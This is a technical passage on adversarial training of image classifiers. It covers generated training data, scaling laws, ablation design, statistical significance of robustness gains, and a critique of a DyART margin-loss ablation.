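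Some methods don't fit the pattern. Entropy-SGD has the flattest minimum in the table by the average measure, but does worse than PGD-AT with early stopping. Weight averaging has the best early-stopped accuracy of the methods without extra images, yet its minimum is no flatter than PGD-AT's on average. This is evidence against the common explanation that averaging works by finding flatter minima, at least in this setting.

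Confidence can also produce a correlation without any change in robustness. Suppose an adversarial image in a two-class problem has a wrong logit 4 above the true one, and a change in the weights widens the gap to 6, raising the loss from 4.02 to 6.00. Halving the last layer's weights would reduce the gaps to 2 and 3, and the loss would rise from 2.13 to 3.05. This roughly halves both the loss and its rise without changing any prediction. Label smoothing seems to show this effect, since it nearly halved the average rise while adding 1.6 points of accuracy.

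Deliberately changing flatness is a better test of cause than comparing methods. As Wu and colleagues increased $\gamma$, the minimum kept getting flatter and the gap between training and test robustness kept shrinking, but beyond a certain point test robustness fell because the network could no longer fit the training images. Flatness therefore seems to accompany a small generalisation gap, but a small gap is useful only if training robustness is also high.

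### More images, real and generated

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to label web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. They kept the 500,000 images that best fitted the ten classes and ran adversarial training on these together with the CIFAR-10 images. Some of the classifier's labels are wrong, but the network still learns from the images where its output should stay constant.

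In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, these images raised PGD-AT's robust accuracy by 7.6 points, more than any other change they tested. The runs with extra images also used larger batches and twice as many epochs. Neither of these changes explains the gain by itself, because when training used only CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 50.60% with larger batches and 50.16% with longer training, both slightly below the baseline.

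The choice of images matters as well as their number. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with another classifier, and the new set of 500,000 images beat the original by 0.7 points. Cutting the new set to 200,000 images lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Doubling it to a million also lowered accuracy slightly, probably because the added images fitted the classes less well. Drawing 70% of each batch from the extra images instead of half raised accuracy by another point. Two papers that report using "500K unlabelled images" can therefore differ in accuracy by more than TRADES adds to PGD-AT.

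Generated images avoid the need for outside photographs. A diffusion model, which turns noise into images by removing the noise step by step, can be trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, with images from a newer one, EDM. They used TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU throughout. The table compares their networks with two from 2021, with figures in percent.

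| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 800 | 87.33 | 60.73 |
| WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 512 | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 1,024 | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 2,048 | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
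| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, EDM | 512 | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Every epoch has 50,000 images, some real and some generated, so a larger pool doesn't lengthen training unless the number of epochs also rises.

Using the better generator added 3.2 points over Rebuffi and colleagues' network with the same number of images, batch size and epochs. The training code was nearly the same, although Wang and colleagues left out CutMix and took each image's label from the generator instead of from a classifier's guess. Using the larger network added 2.2 points with everything else fixed (third row against sixth). Five repeated runs of the smaller network had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so chance can't explain either gain. Going from one million to 20 million images added another 3.4 points, but the number of epochs also tripled and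 the batch size doubled.

Wang and colleagues report that training on EDM images eliminated robust overfitting. That would explain why the gains from data, averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) don't simply add up, since all three reduce overfitting. Averaging added 1.41 points without extra images and 0.73 with them. AWP's smallest gain, 0.52 points, was on RST, which trains on the 500,000 unlabelled images.

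The term "generated data" also covers images from generators trained on other photographs, which can bring in outside information. On Tiny ImageNet, a million images from an EDM trained only on that dataset raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With images from an EDM trained on the full ImageNet, accuracy reached 31.30%, although that run also used a larger share of generated images in each batch.

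### Scaling laws and their ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They kept Wang and colleagues' recipe, including TRADES with $\beta$ = 5, and trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. One of their formulas, slightly rewritten, is

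$$L=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{q}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, and a lower FID is better. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows, but the third remains no matter how large both become. Better images lower the second and third terms.

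Training takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6\,ND$ for an ordinary language model. The factor is larger partly because a convolution reuses each weight at many positions and partly because every update includes a ten-step attack. Wang and colleagues' largest network has 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images, so its training took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

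For a fixed compute budget $C$, the loss is lowest when $p$ times the first term equals $q$ times the second. With good images, the fit then gives a network size $N\propto C^{0.48}$ and a number of images $D\propto C^{0.52}$. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and have 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its data.

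Experiments supported the prediction. With about the same compute, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above Wang and colleagues' network, which is more than three times as large. The smaller network's training images also came from a slightly better generator. A WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. This was three points above Wang and colleagues' result, though a modified architecture had by then raised that result to 71.07% on RobustBench.

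Neither record came from a new objective. The 73.71% is almost 20 points above the 53.83% that Pang and colleagues got from well-tuned TRADES on a WRN-34-10 without extra images, and both networks used the TRADES loss. Apart from its data and size, the record network differs from plain TRADES mainly in its weight averaging, SiLU activations, mild label smoothing and learning-rate schedule. In Gowal and colleagues' runs with extra images, weight averaging and SiLU separately added 0.7 and 1.1 points, and label smoothing had no clear effect. If those figures carry over even roughly, data and scale account for most of the 20 points. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still treat the recipe as the state of the art and list three later papers that build on it.

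The scaling laws also predict a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues compared this with human performance by having three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. A bound of 8/255 evidently doesn't always preserve what a person sees in a picture this small.

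The two figures are strikingly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure comes from three of the paper's own researchers, and the attack targeted the network, not them. The ceiling extrapolates far beyond the experiments, since the scaling estimate puts human-level accuracy at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the compute of the largest run. It also applies to only one family of networks trained with one loss, and a better objective or architecture could change the constants, including the floor $E$.

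### Do new objectives still help when data are plentiful?

A method that mainly reduces overfitting should lose its advantage once there are enough images, as MART did. Its gain of 1.1 points over PGD-AT disappeared when Gowal and colleagues added unlabelled images, while the gain from TRADES stayed at about one point. The extra images also changed which training attack worked best for TRADES. With CIFAR-10 alone, maximizing cross-entropy gave 0.85 points more than maximizing KL divergence, but with the extra images it gave 0.47 points less. An objective tuned on 50,000 images may therefore not be the best one for millions.

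Many new objectives have been tested mainly without extra data. On a WRN-28-10, Luo and colleagues' HICAT scored almost nine points lower than TRADES trained with a million EDM images. HICAT could still improve results when combined with those images, but outperforming other networks that score in the low fifties doesn't show that it would. The evidence for Kanai and colleagues' SOVR is stronger because it still gave a gain when training included a million synthetic images.

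Huang and colleagues test a new term directly in the setting with plentiful data. They add noise to a clean image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and record the model's internal features $h^{\text{DR}}$. The classifier's features on the adversarial image, $h(x')$, go through a small trainable network $g$, and training rewards similarity between the two:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,h^{\text{DR}}\big)$$

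Only the classifier runs at test time, so the method adds no randomness or extra layers that might hinder an attack. Huang and colleagues compare it with Wang and colleagues' recipe on CIFAR-10, using 1, 20 and 50 million generated images. They report consistent gains in clean and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If independent runs reproduce these gains, the training objective still matters when overfitting is no longer the main problem.

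On CIFAR-10, the frozen model is the same EDM that generated the images, so the new term adds no photographs. But it gives the classifier a second teacher, so it is more than a change of loss. Huang and colleagues found that a simple classifier on the frozen features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, though much less well than an adversarially trained one. This makes the features a plausible source of the gain. To test whether the gain depends on diffusion features or whether any good teacher would produce it, the classifier could be aligned with an equally large network trained on the same images, but not by removing noise.

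## How can an experiment credit a gain to a single change?

Papers often introduce a new objective together with other changes. Huang and colleagues' alignment term adds a second network, and the published TRADES network was trained with early stopping, while its baseline was not. To credit a gain to one change, an experiment must rule out each of the other explanations with its own control.

| Requirement | Rival explanation it removes |
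|---|---|
| Change one thing at a time | Something else that changed in the same run, such as weight decay, caused the gain |
| Give both methods the same number of tuning runs | The new method had more chances at a good or lucky result |
| Give both methods the same compute | Longer training, more attack steps or a helper network caused the gain |
| Choose checkpoints on attacked validation images | The baseline had overfitted, or the choice suited the test images |
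| Train each method with several random seeds | The two runs differed by chance |
| Test with an attack that played no part in training | The network learned to defeat one attack |
| Compare at equal clean accuracy | The method gave up clean accuracy for robustness, which the baseline could also do |

The first two requirements can conflict. A new loss may need its own learning rate or penalty strength, so fixing every setting at the baseline's values can be unfair to it, but tuning only the new method is unfair to the baseline. The best compromise is to search the same ranges for both, with the same number of runs. The number of runs matters because picking the best of several scores raises the result even if tuning has no effect. If ten settings of a new method are all exactly as good as the baseline, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of the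 ten will score, on average, 0.38 points above the baseline's average.

Gradient computations are a useful unit of compute. PGD-AT with ten attack steps needs 11 per weight update. A method that adds a second ten-step attack needs at least 21, so the baseline should be allowed nearly twice as many updates or a longer attack.

Researchers can compare methods at equal clean accuracy by training the baseline at several strengths and finding its robust accuracy at the point where its clean accuracy matches the new method's. For TRADES, they can vary the penalty weight $\beta$. PGD-AT has no penalty, but changing the training bound has much the same effect.

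Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, follow a protocol that meets several of these requirements. They trained two networks for each setting, used accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images to decide when to stop training and which network to keep, and then reported accuracy under AutoAttack combined with another targeted attack. One weakness is that selecting by PGD can favour a network that masks its gradients. The final attack would expose such a network, but the better one might already have been discarded.

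### When components work only together

An experiment that changes one thing at a time still needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters, as Rebuffi and colleagues' results for CutMix and weight averaging show. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The ordinary augmentation pads each image and takes a random crop.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
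|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 53.66 | 54.44 | 0.8 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.50 | 5.0 |
| Gain from CutMix | −1.1 | 3.1 | |

(The score for CutMix alone is inferred. Rebuffi and colleagues report that an ensemble of two CutMix networks reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one network, and the single network can't have used averaging, since with it CutMix scored 57.50%.)

CutMix and weight averaging together add 3.8 points. An experimenter who adds each one separately to the baseline credits CutMix with −1.1 points and averaging with 0.8, and would probably abandon CutMix. An experimenter who removes each one separately from the full method credits CutMix with 3.1 and averaging with 5.0, which add up to more than twice the total gain. Both sets of measurements are correct, but the first measures each change without the other and the second measures it with the other present, and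 about four points of robustness appear only when the two are combined. Averaging each change's credit over the two possible orders gives 1.0 for CutMix and 2.9 for weight averaging, which match the total gain apart from rounding, but this is a convention for dividing the joint effect and doesn't explain its cause.

Rebuffi and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the joint effect. Without CutMix, robust overfitting adds progressively worse networks to the weight average. CutMix keeps robust accuracy level while the individual mistakes keep changing, so averaging the weights works roughly like letting several equally good networks vote. In three snapshots from one run, tested on 10,000 images, each network made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made. Part of the interaction may come from tuning, though, because the default averaging rate was $\tau$ = 0.999 and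 the ordinary augmentation did best at 0.9925.

The benefit of CutMix also depends on data and network size. With averaging and 500,000 extra images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% for the WRN-28-10 but raised it from 65.88% to 66.56% for the much larger WRN-70-16.

An ablation that only removes components one at a time can make two components look unimportant when they do the same job. If a penalty and early stopping both prevent robust overfitting, adding either one to a method that has neither raises robustness a lot, but removing either one from the full method lowers it only slightly because the other still prevents the overfitting.

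Testing every combination of components shows what each one contributes, but soon requires many training runs. Five components give 32 combinations, or 96 runs with three seeds each. A check that takes fewer runs is to measure each component's effect twice, once by adding it to the baseline and once by removing it from the full method. If the two effects differ by more than chance would explain, the component interacts with the others, and a single number for its contribution would be misleading.

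### How large must a gain be?

A score depends partly on chance in the selection of test images, in the attack, and in the training run.

For a network with robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error from the choice of images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, this is 0.5 points. If two such networks were tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of their difference would be 0.71 points, and most of the gains in this field would be hard to distinguish from chance.

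Researchers normally test both networks on the same images, which helps because many images are easy or hard for both. Only the images on which the networks disagree affect the difference. If a share $b$ of the images is right only for the new network and a share $c$ only for the old one, then

$$\text{difference}=b-c,\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose exactly one of the two networks is right on 800 of 10,000 test images, or 8%. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 0.28 percentage points. If the new network is right on 440 of those 800 images and the old one on the other 360, the new network leads by 0.8 points, or 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck.

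Real networks can disagree more than this. Rebuffi and colleagues' snapshots came from the same run, yet each had 888 unshared errors, which implies that two snapshots disagreed on nearly 18% of the images on average. The standard error is then at least 0.42 points, so a lead of 0.8 points is at most 1.9 standard errors. Readers can't calculate this from two accuracy figures alone, so it helps if a paper publishes its results for each image.

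The attack's own randomness matters much less. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks and found that the results varied very little.

None of these figures includes variation between training runs, because they all treat the two networks as fixed. A claim about a training method needs that variation too. Several papers have measured it by training the same method repeatedly:

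- In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten networks with each augmentation. The results were 54.44 ± 0.39% for padding and cropping and 57.50 ± 0.24% for CutMix, both with weight averaging.
- *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs on a ResNet-18 under PGD-100. The standard deviation was 0.18 points for plain adversarial training and 0.13 for the new method.
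- *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15.
- *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) used three runs per method and an attack that changes only a few pixels. The standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 0.7.

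Together with the 0.10 to 0.23 points that Pang, Wang, Gowal and their colleagues measured, these results suggest a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points for ordinary CIFAR-10 training at 8/255. If it is 0.25, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.35, so a half-point gain based on one run per method is weak evidence of an improvement. With three runs per method, a gain has to exceed about 0.57 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. The threshold falls to 0.36 with five runs and 0.23 with ten.

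Repeated runs guard only against chance. The self-distillation method in the 2023 paper averaged 54.91% against 52.6% for the baseline, a gain far too large for seed variation to explain. But if PGD-100 overestimates the new method's robustness, it will do so in all five runs. An average can also hide that the runs had two distinct outcomes. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, TRADES masked its gradients with some seeds but not others, so each run's score is more useful than a mean and standard deviation.

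### Taking a margin method apart

An attempt to find out which parts of a complex method matter shows what happens when an experiment doesn't meet some of these requirements. The method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), comes from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023). It tries to enlarge each image's input margin, the smallest change in pixel values that takes the image to the decision boundary. A measurement on PGD-AT motivated the method. A single training update moved the boundary closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of it.

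DyART adds a loss on the input margin $R$ to the clean cross-entropy:

$$h(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}\ \text{ if } R<r_0,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

It uses a version of FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, to find the nearest boundary point $\hat{x}$. The update then follows the exact gradient of the margin with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta h(R)=\frac{h'(R)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat{x})\|_1}\,\nabla_\theta m(\hat{x})$$

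where $m$ is the logit margin. Because $h'$ is negative, the optimiser raises the logit margin at $\hat{x}$, which pushes the boundary away from the image. DyART therefore trains on a perturbed image, as PGD-AT does. To save computation, it replaces the boundary with a "soft" one based on a smooth combination of all the rival logits.

Xu and colleagues compared methods fairly carefully, using the same weight decay, weight averaging and schedule for each. On a WRN-28-10, DyART reached 54.69% under AutoAttack and 85.55% clean accuracy, against 53.20% and 85.65% for PGD-AT. The robust gain is 1.5 points, and the reported uncertainty on each robust score is about 0.15 points. DyART also beat TRADES by 0.4 points at 8/255, but TRADES was ahead at 12/255 and 16/255. The comparison supports DyART as a whole but doesn't show which part of it is responsible for the gain.

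William Brooks, Marelie Davel and Coenraad Mouton took up that question in *Does simple trump complex?* They started from a simpler method by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), which estimates the margin from the slope at the clean image:

$$R\approx\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

The simple method penalises any margin below a target $\gamma$ by the shortfall, $\gamma-R$, and treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights. Brooks and colleagues added four parts of DyART to it: a burn-in period of ordinary training, the exponential loss, FAB, and the soft boundary. To isolate the loss, they left out DyART's weight averaging and its generated images. All networks were VGG-16s, an older and smaller convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10. For each variant, the table gives the network with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE (Auto-PGD on cross-entropy), and $\lambda$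 is the weight on the margin loss.

| Variant | Clean (%) | APGD-CE (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, $\lambda$ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, $\lambda$ = 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
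| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| Full DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The exponential variant with $\lambda$ = 1,000 beats full DyART by almost 16 points under APGD-CE and has much higher clean accuracy. But it has practically no robustness under AutoAttack, where DyART leads by 33 points. APGD-CE is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, but when Croce and Hein re-tested 49 networks, it found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in only 21 cases, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss did so in 45.

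The simple method may cause the masking because its updates treat the denominator of the margin estimate as constant. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the true margin doesn't change. But if the denominator is treated as constant, larger logits appear to increase the margin. Training could therefore keep inflating the logits, and a larger $\lambda$ would strengthen this effect. Large logits saturate the softmax, which makes attacks on cross-entropy fail. Dividing the logits by a constant and running APGD-CE again would test this explanation.

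Brooks and colleagues drew four conclusions, and they look very different when only AutoAttack counts.

The researchers concluded that burn-in is a simple and effective way to increase robustness. The AutoAttack results don't support this, since accuracy was zero with and without burn-in. Even the APGD-CE evidence is weak. Accuracy rose from 14.29% to 27.64% in the networks with the best APGD-CE scores, but the corresponding figures for the networks with the best clean accuracy were 13.17% and 13.30%.

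They also concluded that it is very beneficial to penalise small margins more heavily, as the exponential loss does. Under AutoAttack the benefit was at most 0.13 points. The gain under APGD-CE probably has another cause. With the published settings of $\alpha$ = 3 and a threshold of 16/255, and with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the slope of the exponential loss changes only from −1 at a margin of zero to −0.83 at the threshold, while the simple loss has a slope of −1 throughout. The two losses are therefore nearly the same for correctly classified images, and at $\lambda$ = 25 they scored within a point of each other. The jump to 49.26% came when $\lambda$ rose from 25 to 1,000. For the simple loss, Brooks and colleagues had tried values only from 10 to 25, and 25 worked best. The comparison lacks a network trained with the simple loss, burn-in and $\lambda$ = 1,000.

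The conclusion that a more accurate margin estimate doesn't necessarily improve robustness still holds, but only in a weak sense. Adding FAB left AutoAttack accuracy at zero, but so did almost every other change, so the experiment couldn't have detected a component that helps only in combination with others. An accurate estimate may well be essential in DyART, because its exact gradient requires the boundary point that FAB finds.

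The last conclusion, that an accurate gradient of the margin greatly improves robustness, fits the AutoAttack results best. But no variant added or removed only this gradient. Brooks and colleagues inferred its importance from the gap between full DyART and the partial versions, which also differ from full DyART in tuning and in how they combine the other parts. The gradient isn't sufficient, since the DyART network with the best clean accuracy in their search (84.89%) used the same margin loss and gradient but scored 0.01% under AutoAttack.

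Other limits of the study make it hard to draw stronger conclusions. It covers one small architecture, reports no repeated runs, and has no PGD-AT baseline to show whether 33.24% is a good score for a VGG-16. DyART's clean accuracy was at least ten points lower than every other variant's. Brooks and colleagues also chose checkpoints with PGD and settings with APGD-CE, so their search could have discarded networks that were actually more robust. Starting from full DyART and removing one part at a time would be more informative, because full DyART has robustness to lose. The most important run would change only the gradient, replacing the exact one with the simple method's approximation.

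### What to look for in a paper that claims a gain

- A strong baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without extra data or weight averaging, well-tuned PGD-AT reaches about 48.5% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 and 52% on a WRN-34-10.
- The same weight decay, schedule, data and averaging for both methods, and a statement of how many settings the researchers tried for each.
- Checkpoints chosen on attacked validation images, for the baseline as well as the new method.
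- A gain of similar size under PGD and AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack if the method changes the network at test time.
- Scores from at least three runs per method, with a gain clearly larger than the spread between them.
- Baseline results at several penalty strengths or training bounds, so that a comparison at equal clean accuracy is possible.
- An ablation that uses the final attack and tests the credited component both by adding it to the baseline and by removing it from the full method.
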